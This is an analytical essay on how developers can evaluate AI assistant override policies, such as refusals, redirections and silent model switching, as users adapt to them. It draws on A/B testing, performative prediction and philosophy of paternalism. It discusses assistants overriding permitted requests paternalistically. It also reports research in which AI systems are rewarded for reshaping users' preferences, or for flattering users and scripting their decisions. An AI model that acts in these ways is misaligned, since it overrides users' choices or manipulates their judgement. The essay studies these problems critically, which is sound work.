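The early studies were right that automatic policies increased saving, but they overstated the size of the increase. A developer could overstate the effect of an override in the same way. If an assistant redirects people in distress to therapists, the number who book a first appointment could look impressive even if few are still in therapy a year later.

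### Spillover into the holdout group

Spillover is an effect of the policy on users who weren't assigned to it. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) notes that spillover can make an estimate of the policy's effect too low or too high.

An estimate of a policy's effect is too low when the holdout group changes in the same direction as the users on the policy. Suppose that, among users who would otherwise tell the assistant about suicidal thoughts, a policy leads 20% of those on it not to. They talk about the policy online, and 15% of those in the holdout group stay silent too. The comparison shows a difference of five percentage points, so the developer concludes that the policy has deterred only a few people.

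An estimate of the policy's effect can be too high when people have more than one account. Suppose each of two equally large groups would normally send 100 requests about a sensitive topic. The policy overrides this topic in one group, and people in that group send 30 of their requests from second accounts that are in the holdout group. The developer counts 70 requests in the first group and 130 in the holdout group, so the policy appears to have reduced such requests by 46%, even though people are sending as many as before. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that a person who uses several browsers or devices can also appear in an experiment as several people, and that someone who resets a cookie may move from one group to the other.

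Two groups of users on a platform can affect each other without any contact. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how this happens through shared data. If a new algorithm leads people to watch more recent videos, and the platform learns from everyone's behaviour, people who still have the old algorithm start watching more recent videos too. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's general router on user behaviour. If its safety routing learned the same way, users on a new policy could influence how it treats the holdout group.

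How much spillover matters depends on the setting. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that it often affects tests of social features, and that they substantially reduced it on the video platform Kuaishou by containing it within clusters of users. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment in which only some patients had access to a chatbot, tested for spillover and found none. Patients without access had similar outcomes whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had used the chatbot. But chatbot users can share workarounds in public, so they may affect each other more than patients do.

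### From 1% of users to everyone

The developer wants to compare a world in which everyone has the policy with a world in which no one does, but a stage only compares two groups of people in a world where some do. If $s$ is the share of users on the policy, $\bar{Y}_1(s)$ is how people on it fare and $\bar{Y}_0(s)$ is how everyone else fares, then the stage estimates the first of these quantities, and the developer needs the second:

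$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_1(s) - \bar{Y}_0(s) \qquad\qquad \tau = \bar{Y}_1(1) - \bar{Y}_0(0)$$

A small stage usually keeps $\bar{Y}_0(s)$ close to $\bar{Y}_0(0)$, because a few people can't affect the holdout group much. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) makes this argument about a field experiment on a video platform. Only 10% of users were treated, and the intervention changed about 0.25% of the videos recommended to them each day. It concludes that this small scale limits interference between the groups but doesn't eliminate it.

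But the smaller the stage, the less $\bar{Y}_1(s)$ may resemble $\bar{Y}_1(1)$. When a policy covers 1% of users, a man who can't get an answer about his medication can ask his wife to try on her account, which is almost certainly not on the policy. Suppose the policy overrides 1,000 people, 300 of whom really need the answer. If nine in ten of the 300 can get it elsewhere during the 1% stage, the policy leaves 30 people without it. If only half can get it elsewhere once everyone is on the policy, that number rises to 150. A developer who measured the harm in the first stage perfectly could still underestimate the eventual harm by a factor of five.

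If other companies adopt the same policy, people have fewer alternatives. In Brown and colleagues' study of age-verification laws, about a fifth of the viewing time on restricted sites moved to sites that ignored the laws. People couldn't have moved there if every site had complied.

A redirection that works well for a few users can also work badly when it applies to many. A crisis helpline may easily answer the extra calls from 1% of an assistant's users, but callers might have to wait if the assistant sent everyone there. A full release may also change norms. During a small stage, friends and forums still recommend the assistant for questions about health or grief, but later people may stop thinking of it as a place to ask them. New users might then never ask it such questions, so the developer would see no change in their behaviour.

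Few people will write a guide to getting past an override that affects 1% of users, but many might once it affects everyone. A policy could therefore prevent many risky conversations in a small stage of the rollout but very few after full release.

### Why withdrawing a policy may not undo it

Developers can say that a rollout is safe because they can reverse it. They can certainly restore the old settings, but by then some users may have changed or left. *Evaluating for the Long Term* gives a notation that makes the difference clear. Let $Y_t(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_t)$ be how a person fares at time $t$, where each $z$ is 1 if the policy applied to that person in that period and 0 if it didn't. If the developer withdraws a policy after two months, the person's outcome in the third month is $Y_3(1,1,0)$. The rollout is fully reversible for that person only if

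$$Y_3(1,1,0) = Y_3(0,0,0)$$

and the same holds in every later month. Even then, withdrawal doesn't make up for any harm in the first two.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats carry-over as spillover in time, where what a user and a language model write at one point can affect how both behave later. Other fields offer some evidence of carry-over. The search engine Bing once deliberately gave some users worse results, and Sigerson and colleagues report that these users first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Bing's results improved, they wouldn't immediately forget what they had learned about it.

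Retirement saving is a closer parallel to withdrawing a paternalistic policy. Choi and colleagues cite Taha Choukhmane's finding that automatic enrolment in one job makes people less likely to save in the next if they have to sign up themselves. The decline did not occur if the next employer also enrolled people automatically. So when the policy ended, these workers didn't go back to saving as they would have without it.

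Carry-over also makes later stages harder to interpret. Suppose a developer applies a policy to 1% of users in January and expands it to 10% in February. If none of the original users have left, a tenth of the people on the policy have already had a month to adapt. If the developer instead randomly assigns users to new groups, some people in the new holdout group have already been on the policy. If the developer changes the policy between stages, people may respond to the new version with habits they learned from the old one. OpenAI changed its safety routing within weeks of introducing it, so later data may partly reflect what users had learned about the first version.

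Suppose a developer applies a policy to 10,000 users in one stage of a rollout, and the policy leads 200 of them to leave and another 300 to stop raising a topic. The developer then withdraws it. Over the next month, 50 of those who left return, and 100 of those who dropped the topic raise it again. If the developer compares the month before withdrawal with the month after, it will see only a small recovery, because the other 350 people still behave differently. It may then conclude that the policy never had much effect.

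Some of these people may have lost very little, but a person who has decided never to mention suicidal thoughts to an assistant again could be worse off for years. A small first stage limits how many people this can happen to, which is a better argument for staged rollouts than reversibility.

### Retuning a policy on data it has shaped

A developer will probably adjust an override policy during the rollout. After each stage, it might use the latest data to choose the threshold score a message must reach on a detector to trigger an override. But that data comes from people who have been using the assistant under the previous threshold.

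*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this problem. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the developer's setting, such as a threshold, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when the developer uses it. A loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the setting does on a data point $Z$. A setting is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces itself:

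$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A setting is optimal if it does best once the response to each setting is taken into account:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Unlike the first formula, the second lets the data change with each setting the developer compares. A developer who keeps retuning on the latest data is looking for a stable point and may never find the optimal one.

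Suppose 1,000 people write to an assistant about distress, and 100 of them are in danger. A detector scores each person's messages as low, medium or high. A strict policy triggers an override at medium and high scores, and a lenient one only at high scores. Assume that an override helps anyone in danger, that each needless override counts as 1 unit of harm, and that each person in danger whom the policy misses counts as 10.

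Under the lenient policy, people write openly. Of the 100 people in danger, 80 score high and 20 medium. Of the other 900, 10 score high, 290 medium and 600 low. Under the strict policy, people learn to tone down what they write. Of those in danger, only 20 score high, 40 medium and 40 low. Of the rest, 5 score high, 95 medium and 800 low. The table shows the cost the developer calculates for each policy from each set of data.

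| Data from | Cost of strict policy | Cost of lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| The strict policy | 500 | 805 |
| The lenient policy | 300 | 210 |

If the developer starts with the strict policy, its data suggests that relaxing the policy would raise the cost from 500 to 805, so it keeps the policy. But if it relaxed the policy and people began to write openly again, the cost would fall to 210. Both policies are stable, because each has the lower cost on the data collected under it, but only the lenient one is optimal.

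A short trial of the lenient policy might not reveal this, because people who had learned to tone down their messages would probably continue for a while, and the trial would at first seem to confirm the figure of 805. The developer also probably wouldn't know about the 40 people in danger who score low. Without them, the figure would seem to be only 100 for the strict policy and 405 for the lenient one, and the case for staying strict would look even stronger.

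*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a similar explanation of stability, in which the data a stable predictor produces can't prove that another predictor would be better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares this to people feeling reassured when they hear their own opinions repeated.

Repeated retuning can also end well. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and has a single, clearly defined minimum, and if the data changes only a little when the setting does. They also prove that, under similar conditions, every stable point is near an optimal one. The example above doesn't meet these conditions because it has only two settings and people respond strongly to a switch between them.

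But "near" may not be near enough. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which retuning leads to the worst possible setting. In a simple version of it, the developer can choose any $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the response is $z = 0.75\theta$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

If the developer starts at $\theta = 1$, then $z = 0.75$ and the loss is −0.25, the lowest it can be once people have responded. Based on data from that setting, moving to $\theta = 0.75$ should reduce the loss to about −0.28. But after people respond to the new setting, $z$ falls to about 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Each further step also looks like an improvement on the latest data but raises the loss, until $\theta$ approaches 0, where the loss is highest. Miller and colleagues chose these formulas to prove a point, so the example doesn't show how often this happens with real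 users.

Even the optimal threshold may be worse for users than having no override policy. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues don't consider the case where nobody deploys the system. A developer could therefore find the best threshold without learning whether users would be better off with no overrides.

### What staged rollouts do catch

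Staged rollouts are good at catching harm that is large, immediate and common. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a holdout group complain in the first week, compared with 200 of the 10,000 people on the policy. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The developer can stop the rollout before the policy reaches anyone else, as Microsoft did with the msn.com button.

Rare harm is much harder to detect. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, only about 15 users in a group of 10,000 would show signs of suicidal planning. If three of those 15 came to serious harm in the group without the policy, and six of 15 in the group with it, the developer couldn't tell whether the policy caused the difference.

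A staged rollout can also mislead if the developer chooses the wrong metric. Sadeghi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a bug showed people a blank page. Page views rose sharply because people kept refreshing it. A developer who counted messages after an override could similarly mistake repeated attempts for enthusiasm.

There is good evidence that short experiments usually get the direction of an effect right. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. A team at Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find one. Most experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare and published work overstates them because they make interesting stories.

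This evidence may not apply fully to override policies. It mostly concerns engagement and business results, not how users fare. The experts said reversals are more common when a platform changes the signals it uses to judge the quality or relevance of content, as YouTube did. An override policy may be closer to that kind of change than to a typical product change. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so they know less about how those effects develop. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is still scarce.

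Releasing a policy to everyone at once would usually be worse than a staged rollout. Users would still need time to learn the policy, and withdrawing it still wouldn't bring back everyone who had left, but any harm would reach all users instead of a few. The developer would see the policy at full scale, but without a holdout group it couldn't easily tell whether a doubling in complaints was caused by the policy, a news story about it or a new model released the same week.

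## If users adapt to an override and come to accept it, has it served them?

Adaptation distorts the evidence about an override policy, but it may also be the reason for having the policy. A man might ask ChatGPT for a diagnosis, get a list of questions for his doctor instead, and ask for the list next time. If the list helps him more than a diagnosis would have, his new habit is one of the policy's benefits. A developer that excluded adaptation from its estimate of the policy's effects would leave out that benefit.

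Let $p_k^0$ and $p_k^1$ be the shares of requests of type $k$ without and with the policy, and let $v_k^0$ and $v_k^1$ be how much such a request benefits the person who sends it. If people send the same number of requests either way, the policy's effect per request splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k p_k^1 v_k^1 - \sum_k p_k^0 v_k^0 = \sum_k p_k^0\,(v_k^1 - v_k^0) + \sum_k (p_k^1 - p_k^0)\,v_k^1$$

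The first sum on the right is the effect on the requests people used to send, and the second is the effect of their sending different ones.

Suppose that without the policy, 80 of every 100 health requests ask for a diagnosis and bring one unit of benefit each, while 20 ask for help preparing for an appointment and bring three each. The policy overrides the diagnosis requests and halves their benefit, so if people keep making the same requests, they lose 40 units. If they instead replace 50 of the 80 diagnosis requests with requests for help preparing for an appointment, they gain 125 units, and the policy leaves them 85 units better off overall. If they replace those 50 with small talk that benefits nobody, they lose another 25 units, and the policy leaves them 65 units worse off. The override has the same effect on each diagnosis request in both cases.

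So the developer should leave adaptation in. The average effect on everyone exposed to the policy already includes whatever people gain or lose by adapting. The gains are hard to tell from the losses, because the logs contain requests and ratings but not $v$.

### Benefits and costs of adapting

Whether an override was right for the request does not determine whether it leaves the user better off. Suppose an assistant refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug. The refusal is a mistake, but if it gets her into the habit of checking her hospital's guidance, which is more reliable, she is better off. The same assistant might rightly withhold information that a man in crisis could use to hurt himself. If he then decides never to mention his state of mind to the assistant again, he may be worse off in the long run, even though a clinician grading the reply would approve of it.

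Expert grading of replies, like the grading OpenAI did for its October 2025 update, can show whether overrides were right for the requests but not whether users are better off, which depends partly on what they do next.

| What the user does | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Learns to ask for something that helps more | Benefit |
| Takes the question to a doctor or friend who answers it better | Benefit |
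| Rewords the request and gets the same answer | Neither, apart from the lost time |
| Gets an equally good answer from another service | Neither, apart from the trouble of switching |
| Hides distress, or leaves out facts the assistant needs | Cost |
| Gives up on a question she had good reason to ask | Cost |
| Stops wanting the answer | Depends on why |

If a user gets around an override by rewording her request, the override counts as neither helping nor harming her, even if the answer is harmful. She misses the protection the policy was supposed to give, but she would have had the same answer without the policy. Many of these cases look the same in the logs.

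The hardest case to judge is the user who stops wanting the answer. Two men in Tang and colleagues' interviews came to accept refusals. One calmed down and seems to have learned something, but the other still felt that nobody could help him and may have given up.

### Consent after the fact

A developer might argue that an override is justified if it receives later endorsement, meaning that users come to approve of it after it has happened.

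The idea goes back to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972), which describes parents' restrictions on a child as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin calls this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, not what the child welcomes now.

Dworkin doesn't extend this to adults. Some philosophers had argued that overriding an irrational adult isn't interference, because it makes him do what he would do if he were fully rational. Dworkin sees no gain in disguising interference this way. He asks what rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or frightened. His model is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said while he could hear the Sirens.

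Dworkin compares such an agreement to an insurance policy. He thinks people would accept some protection against decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, made under extreme pressure, or made without fully appreciating the risks. He thinks they would reject an absolute prohibition on suicide but might accept an enforced waiting period.

This could support an assistant that delays or redirects someone in a crisis, but the support comes from what people would accept beforehand. Later approval matters to Dworkin mainly as evidence. He considers a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt because fastening it is inconvenient. Dworkin argues that after a serious accident, this man would admit the inconvenience hadn't been so bad, which suggests he was weighing it wrongly all along.

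Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) went further and made actual consent the basis for justifying paternalism in general. According to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Carter's condition allows the person to consent before or after the interference. Afterwards, it is enough that the person consents explicitly, or would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

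One objection is that an intervention can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter argues that consent doesn't justify an interference if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if the person consented because of missing information or a logical error.

But it's hard to say what counts as warping. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that ordinary parents, like parents in religious cults, restrict their children and teach them the values that later lead them to approve of the restrictions. If approval never counted when the intervention helped to create it, nobody could cite it in defence of a good education.

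Chwang argues that it matters how the approval came about. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's reasoning. But if a passer-by stops a man from walking onto an unsafe bridge, whether the man later approves still depends on his own judgement of the facts. Chwang admits that he leaves the line between legitimate and illegitimate causes of approval vague.

This suggests that later approval of an override counts for more if the process was open and reasoned. If an assistant refuses to recommend a combination of drugs and explains why it is dangerous, the user can check the explanation with a pharmacist. If she later agrees with the refusal, she has a reason to. If the assistant instead quietly switches her to another model, she may rate the reply highly, but she hasn't approved of the override, because she doesn't know it happened.

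The approval that is easiest to get may be the weakest evidence that an override has served users. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, preferred vague partial answers to refusals. One check, based on Carter's conditions, is to tell users what the assistant withheld and why, then ask them again whether they approve.

Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. The owner can be glad about this and still demand payment for the ruined bag. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means not minding the intervention and giving up any claim to compensation. Similarly, a subscriber might be glad that a more careful model answered her one night but still object to OpenAI replacing the model she had chosen. A thumbs-up from her would show that she was glad, but not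 whether she consented to the replacement.

These philosophers were mostly discussing stronger interference than an assistant's. Dworkin's examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets, and Carter defines paternalism as coercive, whereas a user whose request is refused can usually look elsewhere. Carter mentions but doesn't use a broader definition by David Donaldson, which includes giving people food vouchers when they would prefer money and the giver could provide either equally well. Many overrides fit that description. They may need less justification than a law, but that doesn't make users' later approval any better as evidence.

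In John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, he allows stopping someone from crossing only when there is no time to warn them. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that he makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly. An assistant nearly always has time to warn the user, so outside a crisis, the example supports warning the user and then answering more than it supports refusing.

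### Preferences that the override has changed

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people's wants adjust to what they can get. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant, not because he has learned anything about them, and he doesn't notice why he changed his mind.

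A user who can't get an answer about her medication might likewise decide that she never needed one. If the developer surveyed her, she would say that the override was fine. Elster suggests that making the option available again can help to distinguish this kind of adaptation from learning. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as someone lowers the branch, he never learned that they were sour. Similarly, if the user asks about her medication as soon as the assistant starts answering such questions, she probably hadn't stopped needing the answer. But if she doesn't ask, that proves little, because she may not know that the policy has changed.

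The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. They proposed that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) divides the cases into three kinds. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as a signpost helps someone who knows where she wants to go. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with whichever outcome the nudge led to, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it.

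Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a letter leaving her husband, and the assistant suggests couples counselling instead. If she stays, she may come to value the marriage and be grateful. If the assistant had written the letter, she might have come to value her independence and been just as grateful. If a survey found 80% approval both among people redirected to counselling and among those who got the letter, the figures wouldn't show which response was better.

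Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion gives no single answer for life-changing decisions like this one, because people might be happy either way. They think looking at people's welfare may settle some of these cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Most overrides are much less momentous. A man who wanted to know how far an arrow would fly doesn't become a different person when ChatGPT refuses to calculate it. Carter's conditions and Elster's test are probably more useful in such cases.

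Users' preferences from before the policy also have causes, such as advertising, habit or panic, and may not be stable, so they may be no safer a guide to whether it serves them. Hausman (2022) notes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, although behavioural economics has found that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify.

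Chwang similarly argues about consent that the latest opinion before an intervention isn't always the best one, since someone may agree to surgery while drunk after refusing it while sober. He cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the most voluntary decision should count. On that view, a woman's calm judgement a month after a suicidal crisis should usually outweigh what she wanted during it. But if the override frightened her into silence, her judgement before the crisis may be the better guide.

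### Judging an AI system by preferences it influences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. It uses $\theta_t$ to represent a person's state of mind at step $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function $R_\theta$ scores each action $a_t$ the AI takes in situation $s_t$ from the point of view of someone with state of mind $\theta$. The same action may therefore score differently as the person's state of mind changes.

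In their main example, Bob initially wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see them all the time. His original self scores the first such action −100, and his new self scores each later one +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

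Later endorsement corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, which scores everything from the point of view of the person at the end:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. Under this rule the system should convert Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because his original objection no longer counts. The researchers compare eight rules, and all have drawbacks.

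| Whose preferences the AI satisfies | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Often rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's final preferences | Gives the AI free rein to influence people |
| The person's initial preferences | Can lock people in, or make them miserable later |
| The preferences people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on those preferences |
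| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI little to do |
| Preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All possible preferences, which must agree that the AI does no harm | Sometimes only inaction passes |

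In therapy, for instance, satisfying people's initial preferences can serve them badly. If a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, a system that satisfies his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Carroll and colleagues say that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use AI in teaching and therapy.

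The strictest rule in the table is the one that requires every set of preferences to agree. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect from a policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, then

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Applied to overrides, this would require the user to agree, both as she was before the policy and as she became under it, that the policy was at least as good for her as no override. An override that explains a dangerous drug interaction could pass, since someone who wanted to stay healthy before the explanation still wants to afterwards. A refusal to discuss divorce would probably fail.

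The rule is also hard to apply to an override policy because the assistant acts whether or not it overrides. If it doesn't override the woman's request for a letter, it writes the letter, which may influence her just as much.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Dworkin would probably treat her like Odysseus, since she asked for protection against such a change of mind. Carroll and colleagues think it may be unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. They also imagine an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, which soothes her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels content. Her earlier self might be horrified by this, even though her contentment is real.

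Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate replies after reading them. It can therefore reward a model for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A developer that trained overrides on users' later approval could get a model that was better at making people accept overrides but no better at choosing when to override them. The researchers constructed simple examples, which prove that the incentive can exist but not that it has affected any particular assistant.

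### Whose approval the developer has

Even where later approval justifies an override, it does so only for the person who gives it. Carter's condition requires consent from the person who experienced the interference. If a man is grateful that ChatGPT referred him to a helpline, his gratitude doesn't justify ChatGPT lecturing his neighbour about a crime novel.

A developer can't wait for everyone's verdict before adopting a policy. Chwang considers a similar objection, that the person might die before consenting. He replies that those who judge an action by what was reasonable to expect can accept a well-founded expectation of consent, just as they would excuse a surgeon who had been tricked into believing the patient had agreed.

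But the expectation has to be well founded, and a developer usually bases it on users who stayed. Lightning kills people regardless of what they think of an intervention, but people who hate a policy are more likely to leave, so approval can rise simply because they have gone. Some of the people the policy harmed most may also be unable to answer a survey.

A survey that reached everyone would solve this problem but leave another. If 90% approved, the developer would still have overridden the other 10% without their consent, either before or after. It could try to justify the policy as a whole in Dworkin's way, as insurance that users would accept without knowing whether they would need it. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, about eleven of every twelve overrides fall on people who show no signs of psychosis or mania. If each needless override does one unit of harm, the twelve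 people benefit on average only if the remaining person gains more than eleven units.

Dworkin sets a high standard for such policies. He wants the authorities to prove that the harm is serious and likely, and to choose the least restrictive way of preventing it. He would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. Eleven needless overrides for each useful one seems to fall far short of that standard.

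But he was writing about laws, and he also considered how much a restriction takes away. A seat belt hardly affects the pleasure of driving, while a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a person's life. A slower, more careful reply is more like the seat belt. For someone who has nobody else to talk to, an assistant that won't discuss grief may be more like the ban.

### When satisfaction and benefit diverge

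If satisfaction reliably tracked benefit, much of this argument would have little practical importance. Two recent studies suggest that it doesn't.

Nahar and colleagues randomised whether the answers in their experiment on repeated refusals were true, so they could compare the effect of truth with the effect of getting an answer at all. On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated answers about 1.94 points higher than refusals, more than twice the gap of about 0.75 points between true and false answers. They did notice the difference between true and false answers, since they rated the true ones about 0.82 points more accurate.

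Nahar and colleagues also found no evidence that occasional refusals made people trust the system's other answers more. They had thought people might see the refusals as a sign of caution, but participants rated the remaining answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

These refusals weren't paternalistic, however. People may resent a paternalistic refusal more, because it withholds something the assistant could provide. In Pasch's data from Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. But someone who believes the assistant cares about her safety might forgive it more easily, and neither study tested that.

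In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to disempower the user. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

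The ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline for all three kinds of distortion. In some such conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them.

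Some users regretted following such advice. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Their later judgement seems a better guide than a thumbs-up, because by then they had seen what happened. Dworkin expects the same kind of later judgement from the driver after an accident.

The study doesn't show that satisfaction causes harm or that harm is common among satisfied users. It mostly measures the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation. Only some users leave ratings, and those who do may differ from the rest. Sharma and colleagues also say that the pattern may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, which they don't regard as harmful in itself.

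A developer could cite the study in favour of overriding more requests. If people like it when an assistant calls a partner "toxic" and scripts the break-up, perhaps it should ask them what they value instead. But Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, however good its intentions. An assistant would do this if it refused to write a break-up message because it had decided that she should stay.

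So a complaint doesn't prove that an override was wrong, since people may complain about losing something that would have hurt them. But the developer can't treat complaints as the price of a policy that is good for users either. How much a complaint reveals depends on how often people complain about mistaken overrides compared with justified ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{mistaken} \mid \text{complaint})}{P(\text{justified} \mid \text{complaint})} = \frac{P(\text{mistaken})}{P(\text{justified})} \times \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{mistaken})}{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{justified})}$$

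Zheng and colleagues found that the user's motive had almost no effect on how people rated a reply. If complaints work the same way, the last fraction is close to 1, and a complaint is almost no evidence of whether that override was mistaken. With the detector that makes eleven mistakes for every correct override, about 92% of complaints would still concern mistakes, because most overrides are mistakes. With a detector for which only one in ten overrides is a mistake, about 18% of complaints would concern mistakes, even if people were twice as likely to complain about a mistake.

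Therefore, a developer that doesn't know how accurate its detector is can't tell from the number of complaints whether most of them are right. It can learn more from their content. When users reported that ChatGPT's router had reacted to fictional violence in their Dungeons & Dragons games, OpenAI could check the claim against the conversations.

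## Which study designs can still tell whether an override policy serves users?

A developer can't stop users from adapting, but it can compare groups that haven't adapted yet or that have adapted equally, and it can ask people who left whether the overrides served them. Each design accounts for some kinds of adaptation and misses others, so a sound evaluation needs several.

### Replaying requests

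In a replay, a developer runs logged requests through a policy that the users who wrote them never faced. Requests written before the policy changed go through the new policy, and those written after go through the old one. Because the requests stay fixed, the developer can separate what the policy does from what users do in response.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, did this with image generators. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and included 1,893 in the analysis. Each person saw a target image and had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to get a model to reproduce it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt first.

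Without the rewriting, people with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity score (about 0.19 standard deviations). The researchers then ran each group's prompts through both models. If $Q(m, x)$ is the average score when model $m$ receives prompts $x$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the prompts that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 users wrote, the gain splits into two parts:

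$$Q(3,x_3) - Q(2,x_2) = \big[Q(3,x_2) - Q(2,x_2)\big] + \big[Q(3,x_3) - Q(3,x_2)\big]$$

The first bracket, the effect of the better model on unchanged prompts, was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The second, the effect of the changed prompts, was 0.0079, or 48%. People using DALL-E 3 had learned to write prompts 24% longer on average.

Replaying prompts in the other direction gives a different split. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 higher than DALL-E 2 users' own prompts, which could be chance. Measuring the model's contribution with those prompts raises it to 0.0144, or 88% of the gain. The longer prompts helped mainly when the model could use them, so there is no single correct split. A developer should replay in both directions and report both results.

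GPT‑4's hidden rewriting of people's prompts reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%. The rewriting is close to a quiet override, since it often added details or slightly changed what the person meant. But the task was to copy an image exactly, so the added details probably did more harm than they would in everyday use.

Suppose a new rule would override 8% of requests from January, before the policy began, but only 3% of requests from June. Either users have changed what they ask for, or the mix of users has changed. Random assignment ruled out the second explanation in the image experiment. A developer can rule it out by replaying requests from a holdout group and a policy group in the same month, but only at the start, because attrition can later make the groups differ.

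DALL-E also handled every prompt separately, so a replayed prompt was a complete test. In a conversation, replay is reliable only up to the first reply that differs, because the user's later messages respond to the original reply. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressants, gets an answer, and asks how fast to reduce the dose. If the new policy would have referred her to her doctor instead, she might have phoned the doctor, argued or closed the window, and researchers can't tell which from the log.

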